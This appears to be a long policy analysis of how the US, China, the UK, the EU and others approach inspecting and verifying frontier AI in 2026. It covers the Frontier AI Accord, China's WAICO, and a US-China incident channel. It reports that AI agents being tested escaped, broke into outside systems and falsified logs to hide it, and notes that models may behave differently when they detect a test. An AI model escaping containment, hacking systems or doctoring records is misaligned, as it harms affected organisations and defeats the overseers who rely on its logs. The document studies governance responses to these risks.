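1. The company monitors what its models can do, and how well they follow its intentions, during both training and deployment. It looks especially at cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models do not break into other people's systems.
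2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer covers training as well as release, so it would apply to accidents like the one in July. Under the Accord, the board committee ought to ensure that safety warnings reach directors as well as executives. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

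The external auditor is the part closest to verification, but "as intended" is a weak standard because it seems to mean as the company intended. A company could set a lenient limit on how much help its model gives with dangerous biology, enforce that limit perfectly and pass the audit. Business Standard points out that the signatories did not create a common government-appointed auditor or choose a single testing method. In the quoted text, the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, with no provision for sending them to the US government or a foreign one.

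The Accord's wording is also noncommittal. Its signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, objects that nobody can prove such a sentence false. By contrast, "we will admit an auditor by 1 March" would be true or false on 2 March. The Accord uses "will" only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards. The agreements that CFIUS makes with companies to reduce security risks must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

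That criticism is mostly right, but it leaves out a firmer sentence near the end of the text, where the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A journalist or a shareholder could quote that sentence against a company that never hired an auditor, but a court could not enforce it, because the Accord is neither a law nor an executive order. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations over time, but the Accord does not commit anyone to asking Congress to do so.

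### AI as the inspector

The United States has proposed one international verification system that involves AI, but it would check compliance with the ban on biological weapons, not with rules on AI. At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, Trump announced an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He hoped that the UN would play a constructive role. The convention has no inspectorate of its own, and negotiations on a protocol to check compliance failed in 2001.

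This proposal would use AI to do the inspecting, not subject AI developers or their models to inspection. Trump did not explain how the system would work, but it could use software that compares a country's declarations about its laboratories with equipment purchases, scientific papers and satellite images to show human experts where to look. A month later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), addressed to the Assembly's disarmament committee, made the general claim that AI "will increase confidence in arms control agreements". Neither passage describes a working system or names the data it would need.

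The proposal shows that the administration does not object to all international verification, at least for biological weapons. But it would be hard to separate using AI to check for weapons from checking the AI itself. If an American model identified a Russian laboratory as a source of anthrax, Moscow would ask who had trained the model and whether someone had tuned it to implicate Russians. For everyone to trust the system, other governments would probably need to test it themselves, which would be a limited form of the inspection access they lack for frontier models.

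### Disagreement inside the United States

People in and around the White House meeting disagreed about what the Accord had achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership, and Basu interprets this as treating the matter as settled. Amodei called the Accord "a start". Zuckerberg, who is usually less worried than Amodei, called it a starting point for industry-wide standards.

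Some members of Congress want far more. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, wrote in November that Congress must "rein in frontier AI labs", urgently pause advanced development and ban artificial superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. A national pause would still fit Kratsios's principle that Americans should regulate American AI. It would need inspectors, but they could be American officials acting under American law.

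Other legislators want fewer rules, especially from the states. In 2025 Republicans tried to include a 10-year ban on state regulation of AI in a large budget bill, but the Senate rejected the ban. Representative Michael Baumgartner then introduced a bill for a temporary moratorium, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. California's own law on frontier AI, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to commission an audit. Efforts by the administration's allies in Congress to block state regulation weaken the argument for leaving regulation to elected representatives, because state legislators are elected too.

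The companies' requests to the Security Council also went beyond the Accord. Amodei wanted systems for verifying states' commitments. According to Xinhua, Altman said companies should not build systems unless they can give strong evidence that they can align, monitor and keep them safe. Under that test, a developer without that evidence would have to stop, whereas under the Accord it should have its controls audited. Both men told the Council that no single nation or actor should dominate AI, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's view of the race. Their companies have commercial reasons to want common rules, since a cautious company loses less if its rivals have to be cautious too. This does not make the requests insincere, and it may make a company more likely to keep its word once the rules exist.

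### Does refusing inspection hide China from the United States?

Inspection agreements are usually reciprocal, so Beijing is very unlikely to let Americans into a Chinese data centre if no Chinese inspector may enter an American one. Yet American officials cite uncertainty about China as a reason not to slow down, as Vance did when asked about a pause. By refusing inspections, the United States would give up one of the few ways to reduce that uncertainty.

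In its reported statements, the administration does not answer this objection directly, but its officials could make a fairly good case. The country in the lead has more to lose from mutual inspections. If American developers were nine months ahead, a Chinese inspector who worked out one of their training methods might save China some of those months, while an American inspector in China would mostly see methods the United States had already tried. The United States also has other sources of information. Its satellites can photograph data centres, its intelligence agencies can recruit insiders, and its experts can download and test any Chinese open-weight model. Finally, the technology for verification is immature. Harack and colleagues concluded that, as of 2025, states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computations in data centres, so an early agreement might expose secrets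 in return for weak assurance.

The claim about other sources is the weakest part of this case. Satellite images cannot show what chips are computing, and open-weight models are only the ones that Chinese developers have chosen to publish. Americans would most like to know about a model that the Chinese military has kept secret, and they would depend on spies to learn about it. The lead also gives American negotiators a temporary advantage. While it lasts, they can ask for inspection methods that protect their developers' secrets, and they may get worse terms once China has caught up.

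The technology is still immature, which is a good reason not to open American data centres to foreign inspectors today and also a reason to start work on network monitors and secure testing facilities. American engineers could build these and try to defeat them on American soil, without a treaty or foreign visitors.

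## What does China propose, and how far would it admit outside checks?

Unlike the United States, China supports talks at the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. It has also founded a separate organisation, which dozens of other countries have signed up to. China's main policy texts call for testing and for keeping AI under human control, but they do not state whether China would admit foreign inspectors.

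### What the government has asked for

Two documents and a speech contain most of China's official position. The foreign ministry published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) in October 2023 and the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) in July 2025. President Xi Jinping (2026) gave a keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026.

| | 2023 Initiative | 2025 Action Plan | Xi's 2026 speech |
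|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Suppliers of AI should respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws | Respect for sovereignty is a general principle | Does not use the word, but asks for respect for different civilisations |
| Role of the UN | Supports UN discussions on an institution to govern AI | UN as "the main channel"; support for its new panel and dialogue | "Important role" for the UN; a consensus-based framework "at an early date" |
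| Access and barriers | Equal rights to develop and use AI; no "unilateral coercive measures" | Fewer technology barriers; open flow of "non-sensitive" resources | Open source and help for poorer countries; no "overstretching" of national security |
| Testing | Tests according to risk; AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced" | Risk tests, shared information on risks, mutual recognition of safety assessments | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
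| Foreign or international inspectors | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The phrase "reviewed, monitored, and traced" comes closest to verification, but it doesn't specify who would do the reviewing. Review by Chinese officials would be ordinary domestic regulation, while review by an international body would mean China was granting inspection access.

"Mutual recognition" is also open to interpretation. Under such an arrangement, Malaysia might accept a Chinese laboratory's safety test and save the cost of repeating it. This would work as verification only if Malaysian experts had some way to check the laboratory. The Action Plan lists these platforms with training programmes and joint laboratories as ways to help developing countries, but gives no details.

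The sovereignty clause in the 2023 Initiative is mostly about suppliers. If Brazil, for example, required an audit of every AI system in its hospitals, then by China's own principle a Chinese company that wanted to sell there should comply. But the clause would not give Brazil the right to examine a model that the company kept in China.

Xi also wants AI to be "secure and controllable". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies warns in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by China specialists, that control can mean several things in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. A chatbot that never criticises the Communist Party could pass as controllable in the political sense and still help someone hack a hospital's network. Negotiators would have to agree on one meaning before anyone could test for it.

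Arcesati was more struck by another phrase in the speech, "loss of control", which Xi was not known to have used about AI specifically before. But she doubts that Chinese leaders necessarily share Western safety researchers' worry that a system might pursue aims its developers never intended.

At the Security Council, Chinese diplomats have focused on who writes the rules for AI. In December 2024 Fu Cong, the ambassador to the UN, opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" and imposing rules on others, as quoted in China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Council in September 2025 that the world urgently needed to agree on how to govern AI, according to the foreign ministry's account (2025). At the September 2026 meeting, China rejected a "quest for digital hegemony", according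 to press reports.

Fu's objection to imposed rules would apply to an inspectorate that Washington and its allies designed and then presented to other countries, but not to one that Chinese officials had helped design. In September, China requested stronger regulatory frameworks, which might include such an inspectorate or only better national laws.

### Faster development and fewer barriers

China asks for more AI development in all three texts, though it does not explicitly refuse to slow down in any of them. In the Action Plan, it calls for "bold experimentation" and for building data centres faster. Xi said that better laws and norms should let the "fine steed of AI" gallop "with both speed and stability".

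This probably makes a cap on training harder for China to accept than a duty to test before release. A cap on the largest training runs would restrict American developers first, which China might welcome. But if American companies could keep the models they had already trained while everyone else had to stay below that level, China could reasonably object that the cap denied it the equal right to develop AI that it claims for all countries.

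American export controls are the obvious target of China's complaint about "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, though the complaint does not name the United States. The controls have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Xi probably also had them in mind when he opposed "placing one country's security over that of others", since Washington justifies them on national security grounds.

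Export controls also complicate verification. Suppose inspectors counted 50,000 advanced American chips in a Chinese data centre whose owner could legally have bought only 20,000. The Chinese developer might have kept every rule in the AI agreement, but Washington would learn that chips were getting past its export controls, and the serial numbers might help it trace how. So China could have a reason to refuse chip counts even if it had no secret training run to hide. In return for allowing them, it might ask for looser export controls or a promise that nobody would use the counts to enforce those controls.

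Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some Chinese open-source models, though it is unclear whether the reason is safety or a fear of losing know-how. Such restrictions would make China's objection to barriers less convincing.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has put more diplomatic effort into building a new organisation than into describing how anyone would check compliance. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from a European project on Chinese standards. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Its official aim, according to the foreign ministry's report of the ceremony (2026), is to promote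 international cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC counts 16 of the 37 signatories as Asian (including Russia), 13 as African, five as Latin American or Caribbean and three as European. Its list does not include the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any EU country. By November there were 38 signatories.

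A country that signs the agreement becomes a full party only after its authorities approve it. China was the first to do this, in November, when the Standing Committee of its parliament ratified the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia followed with a government decree that took effect on 26 November. The Russian business site Klerk gives the same date for the agreement itself, but the agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, so perhaps only the decree took effect that day.

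The most useful guide to WAICO's powers is an article-by-article commentary by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. He lists these functions:

- matching countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it
- helping members build up their own expertise
- coordinating strategies, rules and technical standards
- joint science and open-source work
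- promoting global governance in line with the UN's efforts
- cooperating with other international organisations

WAICO's functions do not include checking compliance. Magliveras mentions a duty to pay annual contributions but describes no binding limit on training or releasing models. The agreement covers only civilian AI, so a military data centre would be outside WAICO's remit even if the organisation later acquired inspectors.

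WAICO's Council, in which every member has a seat, could in principle set up a subsidiary body to test models. The Council tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. If all 38 signatories joined, 26 would make a quorum, and as few as 18 votes could carry a decision. China would have no veto like the one it holds in the UN Security Council. In practice, a testing body would still need consent from any state whose developers it visited, and a member that objected could leave with a year's notice. Magliveras adds that corporations may contribute to the budget if the Council approves, which would create a conflict of interest if WAICO ever had to test their models.

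For now WAICO deals more with use access than inspection access. Welcoming its founding, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also offered 30 countries an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. In a separate plan from the same day, China promised better access to data, computing power and open-source software, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). A minister in Zambia may well find these offers more useful than the right to inspect a developer in Beijing, especially if Zambia has few people who could carry out the inspection.

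UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Veronika Blablová is more guarded in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Central European think tank CEIAS. She describes WAICO as mostly a container for activities that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks it could still make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing of Chinese models, some of which have safeguards that are easier to bypass than those of comparable Western models.

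### What Beijing knows about its own developers

The Chinese government has more formal powers over its AI companies than its diplomacy might suggest. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can inspect the service, and the company must explain the source and size of its training data and how the algorithm works. Since September 2025, separate rules have required companies to label AI-generated content with both visible marks and hidden data in the file.

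In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China interprets Xi's speech as a sign that China will test models' capabilities more thoroughly before release and tighten the rules on what companies may release. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk firm, writes in the same forum that China has so far concentrated on how companies apply AI and has placed fairly few requirements on the underlying models.

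Foreign governments can't treat any of this as verification. The files go to Chinese regulators, who have no duty to share them abroad and would probably not reveal a secret training run that Beijing had ordered.

The assessments also cover somewhat different issues. The 2023 measures require content to reflect "core socialist values", so a model could fail for an answer about Taiwan that would not concern a foreign biosecurity expert. The measures also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they might not require an assessment before a Chinese company runs an internal test like the one in which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. Labels help viewers recognise a fake video but give no evidence of how a company trained the model that made it.

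Still, the domestic system would make verification easier to start, because China already has officials who know the companies and can demand records from them. An agreement could require some of those records to go to a joint body, with commercial and political secrets removed, and let foreign experts check a sample against the original evidence.

### A Chinese scholar's case for verification

Dong, the Tsinghua associate professor who argues that the safety of AI needs proof, goes well beyond the official texts. Dong writes as a scholar, and the article does not commit the government to anything.

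When Anthropic first released its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave selected institutions access before the wider public. Dong objects that American companies and institutions write most of the standards for judging such models, and that access then follows political alliances more closely than safety records. Dong argues that the language of safety has become a tool of industrial policy and gives export controls "a respectable name". But Dong concedes that a Chinese pledge without external verification would not reassure Washington much.

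Dong thinks the two countries should cooperate before they rebuild trust, not afterwards as people often suggest, because the Cold War rivals used seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections while they distrusted each other. For AI, Dong recommends that third parties run repeatable tests of a model's most dangerous capabilities before release. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. A single certificate would not be enough, since developers update models quickly and a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Verification would have to be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

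The complaint about who writes the tests is fair. If an American institute declared a Chinese model unsafe and the US government banned it a week later, Chinese officials could not easily tell whether the decision was based on science or trade policy. Designing the tests jointly would help, because each side could examine the questions in advance or at least agree on how to choose them. The two sides would still disagree about how much risk is too much, as Dong acknowledges.

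Dong does not say who the third parties would be. Beijing would accept a university in Singapore much more easily than an American government laboratory. The article shows that a scholar at a leading Chinese university can argue publicly for independent checks while quoting Xi with approval, so the idea is respectable in China, but this does not make it government policy.

### Would China let inspectors in?

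There are some reasons to hope that China would accept outside checks. It wants more international governance than the United States accepts, and it has supported UN talks on a governing institution since 2023, when its own models were further behind. Lu thinks Beijing began to take the safety of the models themselves more seriously as Chinese models approached the frontier, and she sees a possible opening for talks with Washington. Respect for sovereignty need not rule out inspections, since China already admits inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

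The less hopeful reading rests on the 2023 Initiative, in which China asks for international decisions to be made by consensus, with a gradual approach and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". If every decision needs consensus, China can support an international institution and still block any inspection power it dislikes. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, argues in the CEIAS collection that Chinese multilateralism depends on "cyber sovereignty", which in practice means deferring to each state's control of information. He expects WAICO to make that approach seem normal. A foreign tester who could ask a Chinese model anything would threaten that control, even if the tester only wanted to check whether the model would help with biological weapons.

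So far the less hopeful reading fits the texts better. China has had several chances since 2023 to propose some form of outside check, and its main documents do not contain one. But this is weaker evidence than a refusal would be, and the reports of the September meetings mention no draft treaty that would have forced China to take a position. My guess is that Beijing will accept jointly designed tests for a few narrow dangers long before it gives anyone a general right to examine its models.

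The new dialogue with the United States could provide better evidence. In The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman describes it as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". American negotiators could offer to submit an unreleased American model to a jointly designed test if China did the same. China's acceptance would be much stronger evidence than another speech about the UN, particularly if the Chinese developer had no plans to publish its model. If China refused even with its weights protected and political questions excluded, that would strongly support the sceptics. WAICO could provide an easier test, since its Council could ask Chinese developers to let experts from other member states repeat their safety assessments.

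## What have the United States and China agreed with each other?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had committed to each other in writing to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither commitment involves inspections. American officials have also described understandings about testing and about military decisions, but only in speeches and interviews, which are weaker evidence of what China has accepted than a text that China has published itself.

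### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of a new government dialogue on AI, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed it on 19 May, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from the Asia Society, an American research centre, says that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington did not at first issue a matching statement.

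The two governments had held AI talks before, in May 2024, when officials from the Biden administration met Chinese diplomats in Geneva. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese side saw those talks largely as a way to stabilise the relationship, while the Americans cared more about managing the risks of AI. Later that year Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration. Asia Society blames this mainly on the talks being run by generalist officials, who had neither the technical knowledge to assess frontier models nor authority over them. By September 2026 the two countries had gone more than two years without official talks on AI, a gap that Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University complained about in *Beijing and Washington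 Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

The new talks began on 20 September in New York, where Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI alongside trade. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). On 24 September, a few hours before he met Xi in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi then stood next to him and said that AI must always stay under human control. According to China's account of their talks, Xi also proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI, *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported.

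The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump, who had previously argued that regulation would help China win, told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The report does not mention a November session of the AI dialogue, or whether the incident channel had started working.

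### The two written accounts

The White House published its account of the Washington summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. Xinhua published the Chinese version the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

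| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
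| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Term for the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Uses "AI"; the eight points do not mention a new term |

The two governments' passages on the dialogue and the channel match so closely, apart from the name, that officials probably negotiated the wording together. Each government can therefore quote the other's text if the talks lapse.

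The United States and China disagree about the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but kept using "artificial intelligence" in the same statement. The name itself matters little, but the disagreement is a good reason to check any claimed agreement against both accounts, because someone who had read only the White House version would think that China had adopted the term.

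The commitments also require little. Neither text lists any facts that a government must disclose or sets a date by which the channel must work. An official could therefore satisfy a duty to "exchange views" by reading out a prepared statement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other.

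Xinhua separately reports that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If a military AI system caused an incident, officials would need to know which of the two arrangements to use.

### What officials have described

On 10 November Bessent said in a prepared speech that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would let them share methods without giving either side inspection access. For example, American officials might explain how they measure whether a model helps a novice make a nerve agent, without letting Chinese officials try the test on an American model. Still, the two countries could hardly design a joint test later without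 knowing something about each other's methods.

It is unclear how much the United States would share. Asia Society writes that in June administration officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main testing body, to pause publishing its evaluations. The US nuclear security agency has tested since 2024 whether Anthropic's models can help with nuclear and radiological weapons, but in a top-secret setting. Even so, Asia Society thinks weapons of mass destruction may be the easiest subject to start with, because neither country wants third parties to acquire them. Cyber operations are more sensitive, since Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure.

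Bessent described the understanding on military decisions in a television interview on 20 November. VOA reports that it did not appear in any written statement released after the Shenzhen talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the countries should ensure "AI remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't mention the armed forces.

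Bessent also described the understanding in two ways, both reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. These would apply differently to a warship whose defences automatically shoot down an incoming missile because a sailor would be too slow. If the software counts as AI, the ship would break the first rule but probably not the second.

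Even the narrower version would be very hard to check. A satellite can photograph a missile launch, but it can't show who approved it, or whether that officer considered it for an hour or accepted a computer's recommendation within three seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in the VOA report that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. He also said that China's armed forces want AI partly to make decisions faster than their enemies, so they have a reason to limit the time humans spend on each decision.

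The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But no text of it has been published, so neither side could cite one if the other later denied having agreed to it.

### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an AI agent being tested by a company in California escapes and breaks into the computers of a port in Ningbo. American officials can't warn Beijing until the company notices and tells them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a requirement, American officials might first hear about the break-in from the Chinese.

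The officials would then ask whether the incident crosses the agreed threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the agent only read some files in Ningbo, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's, which would probably require something like the cranes stopping. A low threshold gives earlier warning, but governments admit a failure each time they report an incident, so both may well prefer a high one.

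Triolo expects that each side would also need dedicated technical staff to handle communication, perhaps in an existing safety institute or a new regulator. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Asia Society doubts that either government has the right office yet. In the United States, CAISI understands the models but has no power over the companies, while Bessent has the president's backing but a small staff at the Treasury. In China, many agencies have some responsibility for AI, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating the risks of frontier models.

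In the Ningbo case, the American message might contain these claims:

| American claim | Could China check it? |
|---|---|
| The agent used these network addresses between 02:00 and 05:00 | Yes, if the port's own records are intact |
| It read shipping files but changed nothing | Partly, by comparing the files with backup copies |
| It escaped from a test, and nobody told it to attack the port | No, not without the test instructions and the agent's logs |
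| The company has shut it down | China could see that the intrusion had stopped, but not whether copies were still running |
| It did not enter any other Chinese systems | Only by searching those systems |

Even the port's records might be misleading. According to VOA, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July falsified logs to try to hide what they had done.

China would learn enough to fix the vulnerability and look for damage, but would mostly have to trust the American explanation. A government could use the channel to pass off espionage as an accident. To rule that out, Chinese experts would need inspection access to the agent's logs or the model itself.

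A prompt warning would still be useful. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that rivals who deeply mistrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If Washington called before the port's operators noticed anything, that would be some evidence that the intrusion was an accident, because spies don't usually disclose their own intrusions. An explanation given only after China complained would be much less convincing. If China found the intrusion before receiving any call, it would not know whether Washington was hiding something or had never heard from the company.

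The Americans would also have to decide how much detail to give. An exact description of how the agent got in would help the port's engineers, but it might also teach Chinese hackers a technique that works on American ports and reveal what an unreleased model can do. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that how long it lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information. The two countries could agree in advance on a short form with fields for the time, the addresses, the systems affected and a technical contact, so that they don't have to negotiate over secrets during an emergency.

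### Why Trump does not want to open up American systems

On 26 September, just after the summit, Trump explained to reporters why he would limit what the United States shares. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said some people say two years. He also said the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead.

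Trump's concern is losing an advantage, which applies much more to sharing technology or admitting inspectors than to reporting accidents. A short message about a port in Ningbo would do little to reduce a one-year lead. This may be why he accepted the channel and refused to "open it up" in the same week. He also said he would "rather not integrate", which sounds more like a refusal to develop AI jointly than a considered view on verification.

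The rivalry continued despite the friendlier tone in November. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said after the summit that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

### How far can the dialogue go?

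Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, he argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He still thinks the dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

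Others focused more on what might come next. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggests an effort to make stability between the two countries last. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could be a basis for more. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wanted the two sides to start by discussing how each sees the risks and what each can do about them at home.

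McGuire could be right about today's limit and Sisson about the foundation, since working contacts might raise that limit over time. Asia Society expects that process to take at least a year or two. It predicts expert channels for testing, political oversight and a few narrow measures instead of a single arms control treaty. Some researchers hope to add verification to the dialogue, which would go well beyond anything the two governments have written down.

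So far, the results from Shenzhen fit McGuire's view better. They consist of a spoken understanding and a promise of guardrails, with no published threshold for incidents and no agreed test. But two months is a short time to build a channel between two large bureaucracies. The presidents' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where observers expect them to meet for the fourth time in 2026. A published definition of a reportable incident would be a good sign, because officials need one to run the channel and the two countries could agree on it without revealing secrets.

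## What do the UK, the EU and other US partners want?

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing serves only those two governments, so America's allies and close partners need other ways to learn what frontier models can do. Most want more outside oversight than the Trump administration accepts, and they also want to keep using American models.

| Government | Inspection access | Use access |
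|---|---|---|
| UK | Rigorous testing, and "visibility" into companies for governments | Wants "access" to improve preparedness, but doesn't specify which kind |
| France | Independent capacity to audit models | A shared open-source frontier model; computing power in every region |
| European Commission | Independent evaluators; an institution to "enable verification" | Europeans able to use the best models |
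| Canada | As the Commission, plus an international board to evaluate models before release | No wider gap between countries in access to AI's benefits |
| Australia, Singapore | As the Commission | As Canada |
| Japan | Exchanges between countries on risk assessment | No specific request reported |
| South Korea | No specific request reported | A global AI hub to spread the benefits |

### A joint call for verification

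Canada, Australia, Singapore and the European Commission backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026. Its first 22 signatories were Ursula von der Leyen, for the Commission, and leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries.

The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by "qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks". This is a clear request for inspection access, but it doesn't specify who decides how much is sufficient. A company might offer an evaluator a week with the finished model, through the same interface customers use. But an evaluator who suspects that the model behaves better when it detects a test might also need its internal records and earlier versions.

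The signatories also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when models cross capability thresholds. A body could enable verification by publishing methods and training inspectors, without visiting a data centre. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding and that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds. The Call still goes further than China's main policy texts, which propose no outside checks.

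Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his support in a Facebook post, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. He wants his country to benefit from AI, but he thinks effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders. He also wants practical ways to bring in more countries. The first signatories did not include Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, the United States or China.

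### Britain: visibility for governments

In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain's Foreign Secretary asked for rigorous testing of frontier models and "a system of assurance around model development". Such a system would cover how a company builds and protects a model, as well as the finished product.

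The Foreign Secretary also said that governments "must have the visibility to understand and assess what AI companies are doing". This means inspection access, but the speech doesn't specify whether every government should have it or only a few with the expertise to use it. The Foreign Secretary added that the leading companies had already committed to provide this visibility, and called it "an offer that we and they should follow through on", though a company can withdraw an offer much more easily than it can escape a legal duty.

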